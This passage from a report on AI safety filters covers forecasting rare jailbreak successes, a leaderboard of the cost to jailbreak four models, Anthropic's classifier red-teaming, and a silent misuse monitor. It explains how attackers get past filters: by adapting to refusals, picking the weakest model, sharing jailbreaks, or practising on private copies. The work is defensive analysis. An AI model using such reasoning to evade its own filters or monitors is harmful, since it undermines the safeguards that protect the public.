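Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S = 1/n$ then gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and converting it back gives a probability:

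$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp(-e^{-\psi_n}).$$

It follows that $-\ln p_n$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and the forecast multiplies it by 2/3 again at every step:

| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above |
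|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a prompt would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

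The new method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4. The new method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer should expect an occasional very large error. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the new method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

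A smaller test used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its tries.

All of this assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt, but did not study this. They also tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, while deployed models answer billions of queries.

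If an input filter is deterministic, every elicitation probability is 0 until the filter's first miss, so there is nothing to extrapolate. A developer could try extrapolating the filter's scores towards the threshold instead, but these experiments don't show whether that works.

### Estimating failures of one in a billion

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has studied failures far too rare for ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem as estimating

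$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,\text{the model's output on } x \text{ has a given bad property}\,]$$

when this probability is well below $1/n$ and the developer can afford only $n$ samples. Random sampling then almost always finds nothing, whether the true value is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

Importance sampling is one way around this. The tester draws prompts from a distribution $Q$ that favours failures and gives each failure the weight $D(x)/Q(x)$ to correct for the bias. If failures make up a tenth of the draws from $Q$ and have an average weight of $10^{-7}$, the estimated failure rate under $D$ is $10^{-8}$. If $Q$ leaves out a whole kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

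Wu and Hilton worked on a very simple case, where the rare event is a small model ranking one particular token first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses a similar task for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. It splits the rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The tester scores prompts by how close they come to the bad output, keeps the highest-scoring ones, generates more that score at least as high, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each of eight levels, the probability is $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$. Estimating each step from 1,000 prompts takes 8,000 in total, plus the work of generating them, while random sampling would need 100 million prompts to expect one failure.

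The center is also trying to calculate such quantities from a network's weights without running the network on samples. Its 2026 result does this with less compute than sampling, but only for the average output of wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The result doesn't yet apply to safety filters, which have trained weights and take text as input.

Better estimates of $p$ would strengthen the transfer bound, $Cp$. If they showed that $p$ is $10^{-9}$ rather than $10^{-6}$, the same bound would cover an attacker with a concentration factor 1,000 times as large. Showing that $p$ is this small by random sampling would take about three billion harmful requests. But estimating $p$ requires someone to specify $D$, and the bound is still vacuous for an attacker who resends one string that works.

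### What it cost to break four models

Testers can also measure how much an attacker has to spend. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer from the same collection of mostly public techniques. They count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

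| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The expert's jailbreaks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert therefore had a concentration factor of at least 26 relative to the random collection. The automatic judges missed 24% of the jailbreaks that people recognised, so the true counts may be higher.

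The figure of $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If none of $N$ random candidates works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about $3/N$ of all such candidates do, which sets a minimum for the average cost of the search. Timm and colleagues report the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they also found no working candidates. The bound depends on the size of the test, so it cannot be used to tell which of these systems is stronger.

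An attacker can also succeed for much less than the average cost. If a random search costs $14,200 on average, an attacker who spends $1,420 has a 9.5% chance of success. For Grok 4.5, spending $174 gives a 95% chance.

The cost of an attack also depends on how it is defined. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks at $24, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also gives $206, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but tests it about 100 times to confirm it is reliable. Both figures include only the charge for using the model and assume the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit.

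### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Among developers that deploy filters, Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of its own. It invited 405 people to attack a 2025 prototype, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and none of their reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate and 23.7% to its computation.

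Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems:

| System | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output filters | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

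The savings in computation are large and well established. If the older pair used about 24% as much computation as the model, as in the 2025 tests, the final system uses less than 1% as much.

The ranking by robustness is much less certain, because red-teamers found only one serious jailbreak in the final system. If that system were no more robust than the two-stage classifier, they would still have had a 48% chance of finding one or none in the same number of attempts.

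Testing the final system took 1,736 hours. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, one serious jailbreak cost about $87,000 to find (95% confidence interval $16,000 to $3.4 million). The result also depends on who is attacking. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage classifier, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

These figures apply only to traffic that passes through the filter. During the 2025 test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the logs.

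### A monitor that flags conversations after the answer

In June 2026 Anthropic began using a second kind of check, which flags conversations for review without blocking them. After each answer, the system asks Claude whether the conversation was harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that on Claude Fable 5 the check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Harmful conversations that both miss don't lower the 78% figure.

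The monitor adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report says that using the monitor to block requests live cut the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who see what triggers a block can keep changing their requests until one gets through. They don't get this feedback when the monitor runs silently.

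A false-alarm rate of 1% would be too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the refusal rate of Cunningham and colleagues' final system. Even for review, it produces many false flags. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones.

Combining flags by account helps a great deal. If a harmless user has 20 conversations and false alarms are independent, the chance of three or more flags is 0.1%. An attacker with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least three. But a security researcher's false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because every conversation may look suspicious for the same reason.

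Silent review has its own drawback, because the attacker keeps any harmful answer the model gives before someone acts. 凤凰网 reports that in one investigation, the monitor found more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer. Whatever limits applied to that account did not keep $T$ small.

### Attack cost as a guarantee

Under a guarantee based on cost, an attacker who spends at most $B$ would succeed with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This would hold however many words the attacker changed and however inputs were distributed, even if the attacker learned from every refusal. It would also cover attackers who falsely claim permission or split a task over several messages.

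Tests can disprove such a guarantee but can't prove it. One success for $58 shows that the attack costs no more than $58 for someone with the same tools, while failures show only that the methods tried didn't work. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search by adapting to the target's responses, because running them at scale would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems, so the floor of $14,200 may not hold for someone who uses them.

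The effort an attack takes also changes over time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that testers had broken every system they examined, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Better attack tools reduce the effort again. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated red-teaming system that would find at least as much as all its bug-bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. If attackers build something similar, cost estimates based on human hours will be far too high.

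Finding a jailbreak can also cost much more than using it. If 1,000 people share one that cost $14,200 to find, each use costs $14.20, and less if the developer is slow to block it. An attacker who can get equally useful help from several models only has to pay to jailbreak the weakest one. In July 2026, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks might have been able to use Grok 4.5, even though two other models withstood jailbreak attempts.

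### Fewer attempts

Bans and rate limits can raise the cost of an attack without changing the filter. Anthropic uses access controls and offline monitoring alongside Fable 5's classifiers. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, a monitor flags 78% of attempts, and the developer closes an account at its first flag. The attacker gets an average of about 1.3 attempts per account and needs about 780 accounts for one success. At $20 each, the accounts cost $15,600. Without bans, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts, costing $100 at 10 cents each.

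The attacker's chance of success also depends on how many requests they can send before the developer reviews flags. With daily reviews and a limit of 200 requests a day per account, the attacker has an 18% chance of success before the first review. A limit of 20 requests a day lowers this chance to 2%, but many ordinary users would find that limit too strict.

The calculation works only if new accounts are expensive or hard to get. With 1,000 accounts and five attempts on each, even a success rate of 0.01% per attempt gives the attacker a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The monitor also needs access to the traffic, which it could not have had for the contractors whose logs were off.

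The attacker must also be unable to practise elsewhere, because someone with a private copy of the filter can make a million attempts that no monitor sees and send only the prompt that worked. An average miss rate gives no protection against this, but a smoothed guarantee with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and fresh randomness still limits the chance of success to 1% for each live attempt. With five attempts per account, the attacker's chance of success is at most 4.9% for each account.

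Whether 4.9% is low enough depends on how many successes the attacker needs. It is probably too high if a single answer could help someone build a biological weapon. But a fraudster who needs 1,000 harmful answers would have to open about 20,000 accounts if each account allows five attempts and each attempt has a 1% chance of success.
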